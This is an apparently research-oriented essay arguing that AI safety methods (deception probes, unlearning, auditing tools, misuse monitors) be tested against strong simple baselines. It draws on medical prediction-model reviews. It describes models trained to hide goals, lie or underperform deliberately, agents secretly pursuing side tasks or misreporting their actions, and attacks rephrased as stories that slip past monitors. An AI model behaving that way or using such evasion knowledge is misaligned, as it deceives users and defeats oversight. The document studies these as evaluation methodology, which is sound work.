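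Later evidence is mixed. *Still no lie detector for language models* found that CCS and another truth-finding probe failed to generalise "in very basic ways". But in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), probes trained on easy examples without labels worked well on hard ones. These methods may work when truth is the most prominent difference between the texts, but that condition is hard to check without labels.

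### Unlearning and filters

*Unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as facts about a person who has asked for their data to be deleted. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried two approaches that take less compute: an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the subject, and a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

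TOFU has 4,000 questions about invented authors, and the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. The instruction had no effect. A filter that searched for the names of the authors to be forgotten blocked 92% to 100% of the answers it should have blocked, and it let through every answer about the other authors. But when the small model Llama 2 7B was used as the filter, it blocked most of the legitimate answers in two of the three versions of the test.

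On another test, with 300 questions about Harry Potter, the instruction halved Llama 2 7B's score for familiarity with the books, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it more. The instruction also cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four choices per question, from 58% to 19%, which is worse than guessing. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy was still 56%. Larger models given only the instruction did better than the small fine-tuned model, but Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed as well as the methods. Their results support the filters much more than the instruction.

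*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) repeats the usual objection to filters, that they leave the knowledge in the model. This objection is decisive if a company releases the model for download, because anyone can then run it without the filter. If people can use the model only through the company's service, the objection matters only if fine-tuning removes the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the vast majority of current fine-tuning methods only suppress the behaviour.

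Thaker and colleagues assumed that users would ask ordinary questions and not try to bypass the filter, so their results don't show which approach is more secure. Testing a defence only against weak attacks has the same flaw as testing a method only against a weak baseline.

Some later researchers have used these baselines. *ICCU* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with two of them, but it modifies one by applying the language-model filter to users' questions instead of the model's answers.

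### Auditing by conversation

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Auditors may have access to the model's activations, so tools that read them ought to have an advantage over conversation alone. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on 56 models, each of which they had trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it.

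An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with the three tools that had a second language model write many varied prompts and then showed the agent all the replies, succeeding 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of the time. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because steering also produced false confessions to faults the model did not have.

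The best conversation tool also did badly on half the models. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but its average was 58.0%. That implies a success rate of only about 31% on the other half, which had learned from example conversations.

The internal tools may have performed worse partly because the agent used them badly. In one case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, a topic closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow the gap. Internal methods have already done better in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models trained to underperform deliberately. There, probes were significantly more effective than methods based on conversation.

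Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, then tested a new method against these stronger baselines. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on that made all the copies describe their own behaviour. They then attached it to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best method in their comparison and 44% with the best tool that read internals.

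The add-on clearly did well against a strong baseline, but its lead is uncertain. In the revised AuditBench results, the best conversation tool scored 58.0%, one point below the add-on's 59%. Each figure comes from 896 investigations, so the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points even if the investigations were independent, which they aren't, because they cover only 14 behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues also report that the add-on performed best overall when they trained it on six of their eight types of model. If they judged this on the test models, the 59% is slightly too high. Three of the researchers had also helped to create AuditBench.

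In another of their tests, the add-on revealed 16 of a model's 52 trained behaviours, while the unmodified model revealed only two. This baseline is much weaker than the one on AuditBench because it lacks the generated prompts that worked well there.

Simple methods have also done well at finding differences between models, an open-ended task for which researchers still hope SAEs will be useful. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved method based on a language model's descriptions performed about as well as one based on SAEs.

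### Safety scores and general capability

A company's new model is probably more capable than its previous one, and that alone might raise its score on a safety benchmark. The company may credit the higher score to its safety training, but the simple baseline for testing that claim is an equally capable model without the new safety training.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated 26 chat models' results on safety benchmarks with a single capability score for each model, based on the main pattern in their results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers fit human preferences. It was between −0.28 and −0.43 for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on them.

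These correlations are imprecise because the sample size is the number of models, 26, rather than the thousands of test questions. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for another test of human preferences, which has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Several of the researchers had also built HarmBench, the source of the three jailbreak tests, and those tests were among the benchmarks that did well.

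Later tests found no consistent link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.44 for 21 models but −0.16 after they expanded the set to 40. They also found that the correlation between two safety benchmarks went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

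Wang and colleagues found an even simpler rival for one benchmark. R-Judge asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe, and scores it by F1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This constant answer beats five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model that was best at recognising safe records got 97% of them right but scored only 0.702. The constant answer would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly.

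A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful for comparing safety methods. Researchers can test the same model with and without the method, see whether the score changes, and check separately whether capability changed too. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, because later researchers often ignore such norms.

### The cases together

| Method | Simplest rival | Size of test | Who ran the re-test | Outcome |
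|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detectors | Answer length | 11,602 questions, two models | Researchers who also adapted a detector of their own | Semantic entropy stayed ahead; EigenScore barely did |
| CCS | Random probe; top principal component | Three datasets, three models, 50 seeds (Farquhar and colleagues) | Outside researchers | Well above random probes on easy data; hardly better than the principal component |
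| Unlearning by fine-tuning | Instruction or filter | 300 Harry Potter questions; up to 400 TOFU questions to forget | Outside researchers | A name filter worked well; the instruction often failed |
| Auditing tools that read internals | Conversation with generated prompts | 56 models, 14 behaviours | The benchmark's creators | Conversation won |
| Introspection adapters | Conversation with generated prompts | The same 56 models | The method's inventors | At least level; lead of 1 to 6 points |
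| Safety gains in newer models | General capability | 26 chat models | Ren and colleagues, some of whom had built HarmBench | About half of the benchmarks tracked capability; later results were mixed |

We can't estimate from these cases how often safety methods fail to beat simple baselines, because the cases came to light when someone looked for a fault, and people tend to look where they already suspect one. That estimate would take a systematic review.

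### What a systematic review would need

Nobody seems to have published a systematic review of claims that safety methods outperform alternatives. The closest large reviews cover safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 benchmarks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) registered a plan to rate at least 30 alignment papers on five signs of careful research. In a pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because independent checks usually come after a paper is published, too late for it to cite them. The five signs also don't include the choice of baseline or the size of a method's lead over it.

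A review modelled on the 2019 medical one would record both for every comparison. It could find papers the way the review of 210 benchmarks did, by searching titles and abstracts from major AI conferences for safety terms and checking the results by hand. It should also cover preprints and research forums, where much of this work appears. The benchmark reviewers stopped analysing papers when new ones revealed no new patterns. That is reasonable for a catalogue of faults, but estimating an average lead requires every eligible comparison or a random sample of them.

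The 2019 reviewers left out papers that introduced a new modelling technique, which removed many comparisons run by a method's own inventors. The same rule would exclude most of the safety literature, so a safety review should include papers that introduce new methods and record who ran each comparison.

The five questions about bias need only modest changes:

| Fault in the 2019 review | Question for a safety comparison |
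|---|---|
| Validation that used the test data | Did the researchers use test cases to choose the layer, prompt, strength or version of the method? |
| Selecting predictors for one model only | Did they search as hard for a good version of the baseline? |
| Cutting predictors into categories for one model only | Did both methods get the information in the same detail, such as the whole prompt and not just its last token? |
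| Giving the models different predictors | Did both have the same labelled examples, underlying model and test cases? |
| Correcting for a rare outcome in one model only | Did they compare detectors at the same rate of false alarms, and defences at the same rate of refusing harmless requests? |

Natarajan and colleagues' deception probe, for example, would fail the second question. Two reviewers should answer the questions independently, preferably before they see which method won. They should also record "unclear" separately from "yes". The 2019 review combined the two.

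A sixth question, which the 2019 review lacked, should be whether the comparison included the strongest simple baseline, such as a prompt, a filter, answer length or logistic regression on the activations.

The reviewers would also need to record the number of independent test cases. For AuditBench, this is closer to 14, the number of behaviours, than to 896, the number of investigations. It would also be useful to record the number of training runs, any confidence interval, and whether the code and data are public.

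Measuring how far a method beats its baseline is harder than in medicine because safety papers use many different scores. For detectors, the reviewers could use the difference in logit(AUC), as the 2019 review did. For methods scored by success rate, they could use the difference in logit(success rate). The introspection adapter's lead would then be 0.24 over a baseline of 53%, or 0.04 over one of 58%. But a logit gap of 0.24 in success rates isn't equivalent to the same gap in AUCs, so the reviewers would need a separate average for each kind of method.

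That makes sample size a problem. The 145 low-risk comparisons in the 2019 review gave an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If safety results vary about as much, a group of 36 low-risk comparisons would give an interval twice as wide, too wide to reliably distinguish no advantage from an advantage of 0.34, the average in the review's high-risk group. A sample of 30 papers spread over several kinds of method would probably be too small, unless each paper contained many comparisons.

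The reviewers could learn more from a smaller sample by running the missing baselines themselves, as McGreivy and Hakim did for ten papers on fluid flow. This work is becoming easier. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had language models build simple baselines for prediction tasks from published studies, and the baselines often performed well. A safety review could do the same wherever researchers have released their models and test data, though those researchers may be more careful than the rest.

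## What does a higher benchmark score leave untested?

A new detector can beat a strong baseline in a fair comparison and still be the worse choice. The 2019 medical review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, reported that 56 of the 71 studies (79%) did not address calibration, and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions. Safety researchers also tend to compare detectors by AUC, so their readers may not learn how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice or whether it works outside its own test data.

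### Calibration

Suppose two models predict the risk of death for the same patients, and model B predicts twice the risk that model A does for every patient. Both models rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUC.

| Patients | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 4% | 10 (2%) |
| 300 | 8% | 16% | 24 (8%) |
| 200 | 30% | 60% | 60 (30%) |

Model A is well calibrated, because its predicted risks match the observed ones. Model B predicts a 60% risk of death for the last group, but only 30% of them die. Doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10% will treat 200 patients if they use model A and 500 if they use model B.

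*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case in which the model with the higher AUC was the worse choice. Researchers tested two models of cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the usual 20% cut-off, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

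Overfitting often makes predicted risks too extreme, and moving a model to another hospital can make them too high or too low overall, though it is hard to guess which. One model of coronary artery disease, developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease, overestimated the risk in Innsbruck even though 44% of patients there had it. Researchers still leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery.

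### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Good calibration isn't enough to show that a model is worth using, because that also depends on how bad each kind of error is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer, about 10% of whom have the dangerous kind. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer should order a biopsy when a man's risk is 10% or more. This doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

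*Net benefit* puts both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of men with cancer whom the model flags (true positives), FP is the number of men without cancer whom it flags (false positives), n is the total number of men, and p is the risk at which the doctor would act. When p is 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have the cancer. Model C flags 80 of the men with cancer and 200 healthy men. Model D flags 85 of the men with cancer and 260 healthy men.

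- Model C: 80/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.0578
- Model D: 85/1,000 − 260/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.0561

Model C is better for this doctor even though it finds fewer cancers. Model D finds five more cancers but requires 60 more biopsies, or 12 per additional cancer, and the doctor would accept only nine. A doctor willing to do more than 12 would prefer model D. Ordering a biopsy for all 1,000 men has a net benefit of 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9 = 0, the same as ordering none, so either model is better than having no model.

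Reasonable people choose different values of p. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors from several countries suggested anything from 5% to 40% for a model of ovarian tumours. The paper concludes that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model "useful". It also examines 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first is that the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and the second is that the measure either is purely statistical or weighs errors by their consequences. The only measure that failed both was F1, which R-Judge uses for judging AI agents' actions.

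### Rare harms

Suppose a safety monitor detects 80% of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. In real use, perhaps only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the monitor would then flag

- 80 of the 100 harmful ones
- 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones

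Of the 10,079 alarms, 80 (0.8%) would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would need to run the monitor on about 37,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

This monitor raises about 125 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches. It may still be worth using if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but probably not if an alarm blocks the user's account.

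Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this choice for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the cut-off by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm, just as a missed cancer counted nine times as much as a false alarm in the medical example. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

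They also tested a two-stage system in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the difference was uncertain.

A method with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms are kept low enough for a company to tolerate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in AI agents' reports to users, such as saying that emails had been deleted when none had. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive cases (18.9%) at a 1% false-alarm rate and 21 (56.8%) at 2%. With so few cases, the true detection rate at the 1% false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%.

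Even these false-alarm rates understate how often an honest task raises a false alarm, because they are per turn, while the detection rates are per task. Tasks averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest tasks.

### Testing somewhere new

In medicine, *external validation* means testing a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Internal validation, such as cross-validation, uses patients from the same population as the training data. For a safety method, the closest equivalent to external validation is a test on topics, models or situations that were not used to build it.

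In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a detector of malicious prompts, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested on it. The detector thus ranked a harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than a harmful one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

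The detector had probably learned to recognise the collections. Many of them contained only harmful or only harmless examples, so anything that identified the source, such as the layout of an email, also revealed whether the example was harmful. A classifier trained to name the source collection was right 96.6% of the time. Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling the scores of separately trained detectors, since their scores may not be comparable. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points within each of the six collections that Fomin checked separately.

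One proposed remedy works better for some models than others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a question to the end of each prompt asking the model to classify it, then trained the probe on the resulting activations. This raised the AUC on two difficult unseen collections from about 0.80 to 0.91 for Llama, but made little difference for Qwen, another model family.

The length of a prompt can matter as much as its topic. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts padded with computer code. A probe that takes a weighted average over all the tokens missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of these long ones, probably because the harmless code diluted the signal. They then designed a probe that averages over only ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. It still missed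 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns.

Lie detectors face a further change when models have learned to lie in training, rather than lying on researchers' instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and to deny it when asked. They tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe learns from true and false statements, the Did-You-Lie probe learns from the model's answer when asked whether it lied, and the third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

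| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but its cut-off no longer separated them. A medical model has a similar problem when it ranks patients well by risk but is badly calibrated.

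They also instructed unmodified models to keep the same secret about the user's sex. The Apollo probe did badly on these models too, so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on them, which suggests that training the models to lie caused its decline.

More varied training data seem to help a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside their assigned one. Natarajan and colleagues had left open whether deception probes would work on agents. On one test, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions.

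This is good evidence that a probe can work far from its training data. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set the cut-offs on the test data, so the false-alarm rate on other work is unknown. The rival monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and might have done better with access to it.

Another of their tests used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' research. A simpler baseline was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This baseline had a median AUC of 0.913, about the same as the most elaborate probe's 0.908.

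### Where medicine is a poor guide

Doctors can record whether a patient died within 30 days, but nobody can directly observe whether a model meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

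Researchers can avoid part of this problem by labelling false statements instead of intentions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Cooney and colleagues looked for a model's hidden belief in its written reasoning and tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that believed its user was a woman used feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French. But showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so these tests can include only lies that some method can already expose. They also favour detectors that read the reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that did so had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

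The case for strong baselines holds even when labels are uncertain, because researchers score the new method and the baseline against the same labels. But researchers also need to justify the labels and avoid taking them from the same material that one of the detectors reads. Uncertain labels also limit what a test can show about rare harms. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, and a test set with that error rate could not confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.008%.

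AI safety tests also differ from medical studies because a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it would do in real use, whereas a tumour doesn't behave better because the patient is in a study. The comparison still needs a baseline, but a higher score for either method is less conclusive. A monitor that reads only actions might do well on agents that make little effort to hide their behaviour, then fail on one that hides it carefully. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison with models trained to conceal their behaviour, and check whether the models act differently when the signs of a test are removed.

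Attackers also adapt to a detector, whereas diseases don't adapt to a risk score. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model asked to classify each prompt. Both missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. Without the rewritten attacks, the test would have made the two look equal.

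This is another reason to include a strong baseline, and it means testers should attack the baseline as hard as the new method. The rewriting was also a fairly mild attack, since the attacker tried only once per story and got no feedback from the detector. An attacker who could keep trying might get past both methods much more often. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, so their results may also be too favourable.

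A hospital can test a model on its own patients before using it, but safety researchers are often preparing for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Results on current models may overstate or understate how well a method will work on those systems. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, but only for lies the models had been instructed to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that simple and elaborate probes performed about equally on most large models. On Kimi K3, however, the two more elaborate designs had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the simplest.

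Of the four differences, this one gives the most reason not to abandon a method that a simple baseline beats today. It does not justify claiming that the method is already better, or that it will be. Researchers who expect the method to do better than the baseline on stronger models can test this by running both on a series of increasingly capable models, and a company should repeat the comparison whenever it replaces the model it monitors.

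## What should reviewers require of a new safety method?

Reviewers can already cite published standards when they ask for a confidence interval, an untouched test set or the code. Those standards offer much less guidance on checking whether researchers worked as hard on the baseline as on their own method, although unequal effort alone can make the new method score higher. Reviewers of safety papers should therefore ask for a few more things, and should ask for more when a paper makes a stronger claim.

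### What the existing standards ask

Some standards list what authors should report, while others help readers judge whether to trust a result. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting standard for clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It has 27 items, or 52 counting sub-items. Authors should justify the sample size, describe the tuning for each type of model, give performance with confidence intervals, and name the measures used in any comparison of models. But TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to build or test a model, so a paper that openly describes an untuned baseline still complies.

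For judging quality and risk of bias, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions about testing cover leakage, sample size and whether the performance measures were suitable. Reviewers answer the questions separately for each model and, as in the original PROBAST, none covers whether two models got equal treatment.

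This leaves a gap, because a comparison can be unfair even when its scores are accurate. Suppose a researcher builds a regression carelessly but tests it properly. The test correctly shows that the regression predicts badly, so its score has a low risk of bias. The questions about model building may reveal the carelessness, but only if the reviewer applies them to the baseline as well as the new model.

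*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to covering fair comparison. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on this checklist of 32 questions for science that relies on machine learning. It asks authors to justify their choice of baselines and explain how they trained and optimised them. It warns that a baseline may be weak if researchers selected it by a different procedure from the one they used for the new model. It also asks authors for evidence that their findings hold elsewhere, and for the contexts in which they would not expect them to hold.

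However, REFORMS is for research that uses a model to answer a scientific question. It excludes research on machine-learning methods themselves, and therefore most papers that introduce a safety method. Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of the checklist could still help such research, particularly when benchmark results directly influence how people use a method. For example, a company might pick a deception detector by its benchmark score.

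The major machine-learning conferences have checklists of their own. NeurIPS requires authors to answer its *paper information checklist*, which reviewers treat as one factor in their evaluation. Under the checklist, claims should match how far the results are likely to generalise. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, for example by saying that error bars would take too much computing. That is a reasonable excuse for not retraining a large model many times, but not for ignoring the error from a limited test set, because resampling the test cases requires no training.

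NeurIPS also tells its 2026 reviewers to consider whether claims are well supported and whether authors are honest about their work's weaknesses. ICML, another leading conference, makes a weaker recommendation in its *paper best practices*, which offers a checklist that "may also be useful".

A review can follow the current medical tools carefully and still not show whether machine learning beats regression. In *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2026) plan a review of models that predict infections in intensive care. They will use TRIPOD+AI to help decide what data to extract, PROBAST+AI to rate bias, and a third tool to detect exaggerated claims. But they will leave out ordinary regressions and list the comparator as "not applicable". This is a sensible way to study how well researchers build machine-learning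 models, but it cannot show whether those models were needed.

### Do checklists change what researchers do?

The most encouraging evidence is about sharing code. Pineau and colleagues, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that only about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require including them, and the share rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened without the checklist. Reviewers can also see whether a paper includes code much more easily than they can tell whether its authors neglected the baseline.

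Promises to share materials later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues describe a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would provide data on request, and 93% of these authors did not provide it. Even when authors do share materials, others may not be able to reproduce the results. The editors of one journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the supplied code and data, and succeeded with seven.

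Medicine has had reporting standards for longer, with mixed results. The first version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, but *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer research, still concluded that reporting needed to improve. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) examined 45 more recent papers. It found that

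- 98% did not report a sample-size calculation
- 98% did not say where readers could find the study protocol
- 93% gave no details of how to get the code
- 49% did not say whether they had considered existing performance benchmarks for the task

These papers came out between February 2024 and January 2025, but TRIPOD+AI only appeared in April 2024. Many of the researchers must have designed their studies before then, so the figures are weak evidence about whether the new checklist works.

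The same review used the original PROBAST tool and rated 89% of the papers at low risk of bias. Dhiman and colleagues had used it on cancer papers from 2019 and rated 84% of the models at high risk. The two teams probably applied the tool's questions differently, since reviewers can disagree about what counts as a serious fault. Research may also have improved in between, but probably not by that much, given how few papers reported a sample-size calculation.

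Missing information makes these ratings harder to interpret. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical texts, cites a review of 216 such studies, of which 211 mentioned no reporting standard and 192 were at high risk of bias, mainly because they documented their prompts, model versions and tests poorly. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review about a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original PROBAST because many of its studies had not reported enough to answer the newer questions about AI, so the ratings would have mostly measured poor reporting.

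A peer reviewer can get missing details more easily than someone who reviews the literature years later, because the authors still have their data and want the paper accepted. Reviewers should ask for things they can check before publication, such as a table of every setting the authors tried for each method. Asking whether the comparison was fair is less useful, because the authors can say yes without showing any evidence.

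### Would strict baselines kill young ideas?

A new method is usually unrefined, while researchers may have spent decades improving its simplest rivals. If reviewers require it to win immediately, researchers may abandon ideas that would have worked later. For example, researchers had been developing neural networks for image recognition since the 1980s, but for years other methods often did as well or better on ordinary photographs. Then in 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. A safety method that only ties with a simple baseline today might likewise beat it on stronger models.

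This is a good argument against refusing to publish or fund a method because it has not won yet, but a poor one for leaving out the baseline. The 2012 result convinced people because the network beat strong rivals on the same images. Without such comparisons, nobody could have known that neural networks had become better. The example is also selective, since people forget the methods that never won.

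Stronger models may improve the baseline too. Prompting, for instance, should work better on a model that follows instructions better, so a new method could keep improving and still never match prompting.

A fairer rule is to require more evidence for stronger claims. Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2022), in *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, propose four phases for testing a statistical method, modelled on the phases of drug trials. The last column of this table applies their idea to a hypothetical deception probe.

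| Phase | What the research should establish | What a paper on the probe might claim |
|---|---|---|
| I | The method is sound in theory and might improve on existing ones | Honest and deceptive answers differ in this model's activations |
| II | People can use it with caution in a particular setting | On this test, the probe beat asking the model whether it had lied |
| III | People can use it safely in a wide variety of settings | The probe beats simple rivals across many models and kinds of deception |
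| IV | Researchers know when to prefer it and when not to | The probe is the better choice for short answers but not for long conversations |

A phase I paper does not have to show that its method outperforms others. It could report that the probe performs worse than prompting and still deserve publication if the difference in activations is new and interesting. The authors would need phase III evidence only to claim that probes are better than prompting in general. By that stage, Heinze and colleagues want comparisons to be neutral if possible, or at least to disclose likely biases.

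They also argue that journals should publish negative results that explain why a method fails, so that other researchers don't repeat the same mistake. If reviewers ask for stronger baselines but reject every paper in which the baseline wins, authors will have a good reason not to look for a strong one. NeurIPS tells reviewers to assess each paper according to the type of contribution its authors selected, which might help if it leads reviewers to judge early demonstrations as early demonstrations.

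The phases can take a long time. One example from Heinze and colleagues is Firth's correction, which reduces bias in regression. The theory appeared in 1993, followed by a practical use in logistic regression in 2002, broader tests in 2016 and 2017, and a paper they classify as phase IV in 2018. Safety researchers can't wait 25 years, because the models they study may be out of date within a year. But the phases can overlap, and a company can use a phase II method cautiously alongside the simple check it already has.

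There are also no regulators to enforce the phases, as there are for drugs. Heinze and colleagues looked through one volume of each of four biostatistics journals and found few phase IV papers. They admit the definitions need more work before people can classify studies consistently. Even so, reviewers can already use the phases to ask what a paper claims and whether it has the right kind of evidence.

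### Eight requirements for an outperformance claim

The requirements below apply once researchers claim that their method does better than another, usually in phase II or later. The middle column lists existing requirements from published standards. The last column lists additions inferred from the failed comparisons in medicine and AI safety.

| Requirement | In a published standard | Inferred addition |
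|---|---|---|
| Compare with the simplest plausible rival | REFORMS asks authors to justify their baselines | Include the first thing a competent engineer would try, such as a prompt |
| Give both methods equal data and tuning effort | REFORMS asks how authors optimised the baselines; TRIPOD+AI asks for the tuning of each type of model | Give both the same labelled examples and a similar tuning budget, and list every setting tried |
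| Keep the test set untouched | REFORMS and PROBAST+AI ask about leakage | None |
| Give a paired interval | TRIPOD+AI and REFORMS ask for the uncertainty in performance | Give an interval for the difference between the methods on the same cases |
| Repeat with new splits or seeds | REFORMS lists randomness in data and training as sources of uncertainty | Repeat the whole procedure for both methods |
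| Test under a shift | REFORMS asks for evidence that results hold elsewhere | Test the baseline there too |
| Release the outputs | TRIPOD+AI and REFORMS ask about data and code | Release each method's score on every test case |
| Claim no more than the test supports | REFORMS asks where the findings may not hold; the *paper information checklist* covers how far claims generalise | Name the baseline and the test in the abstract |

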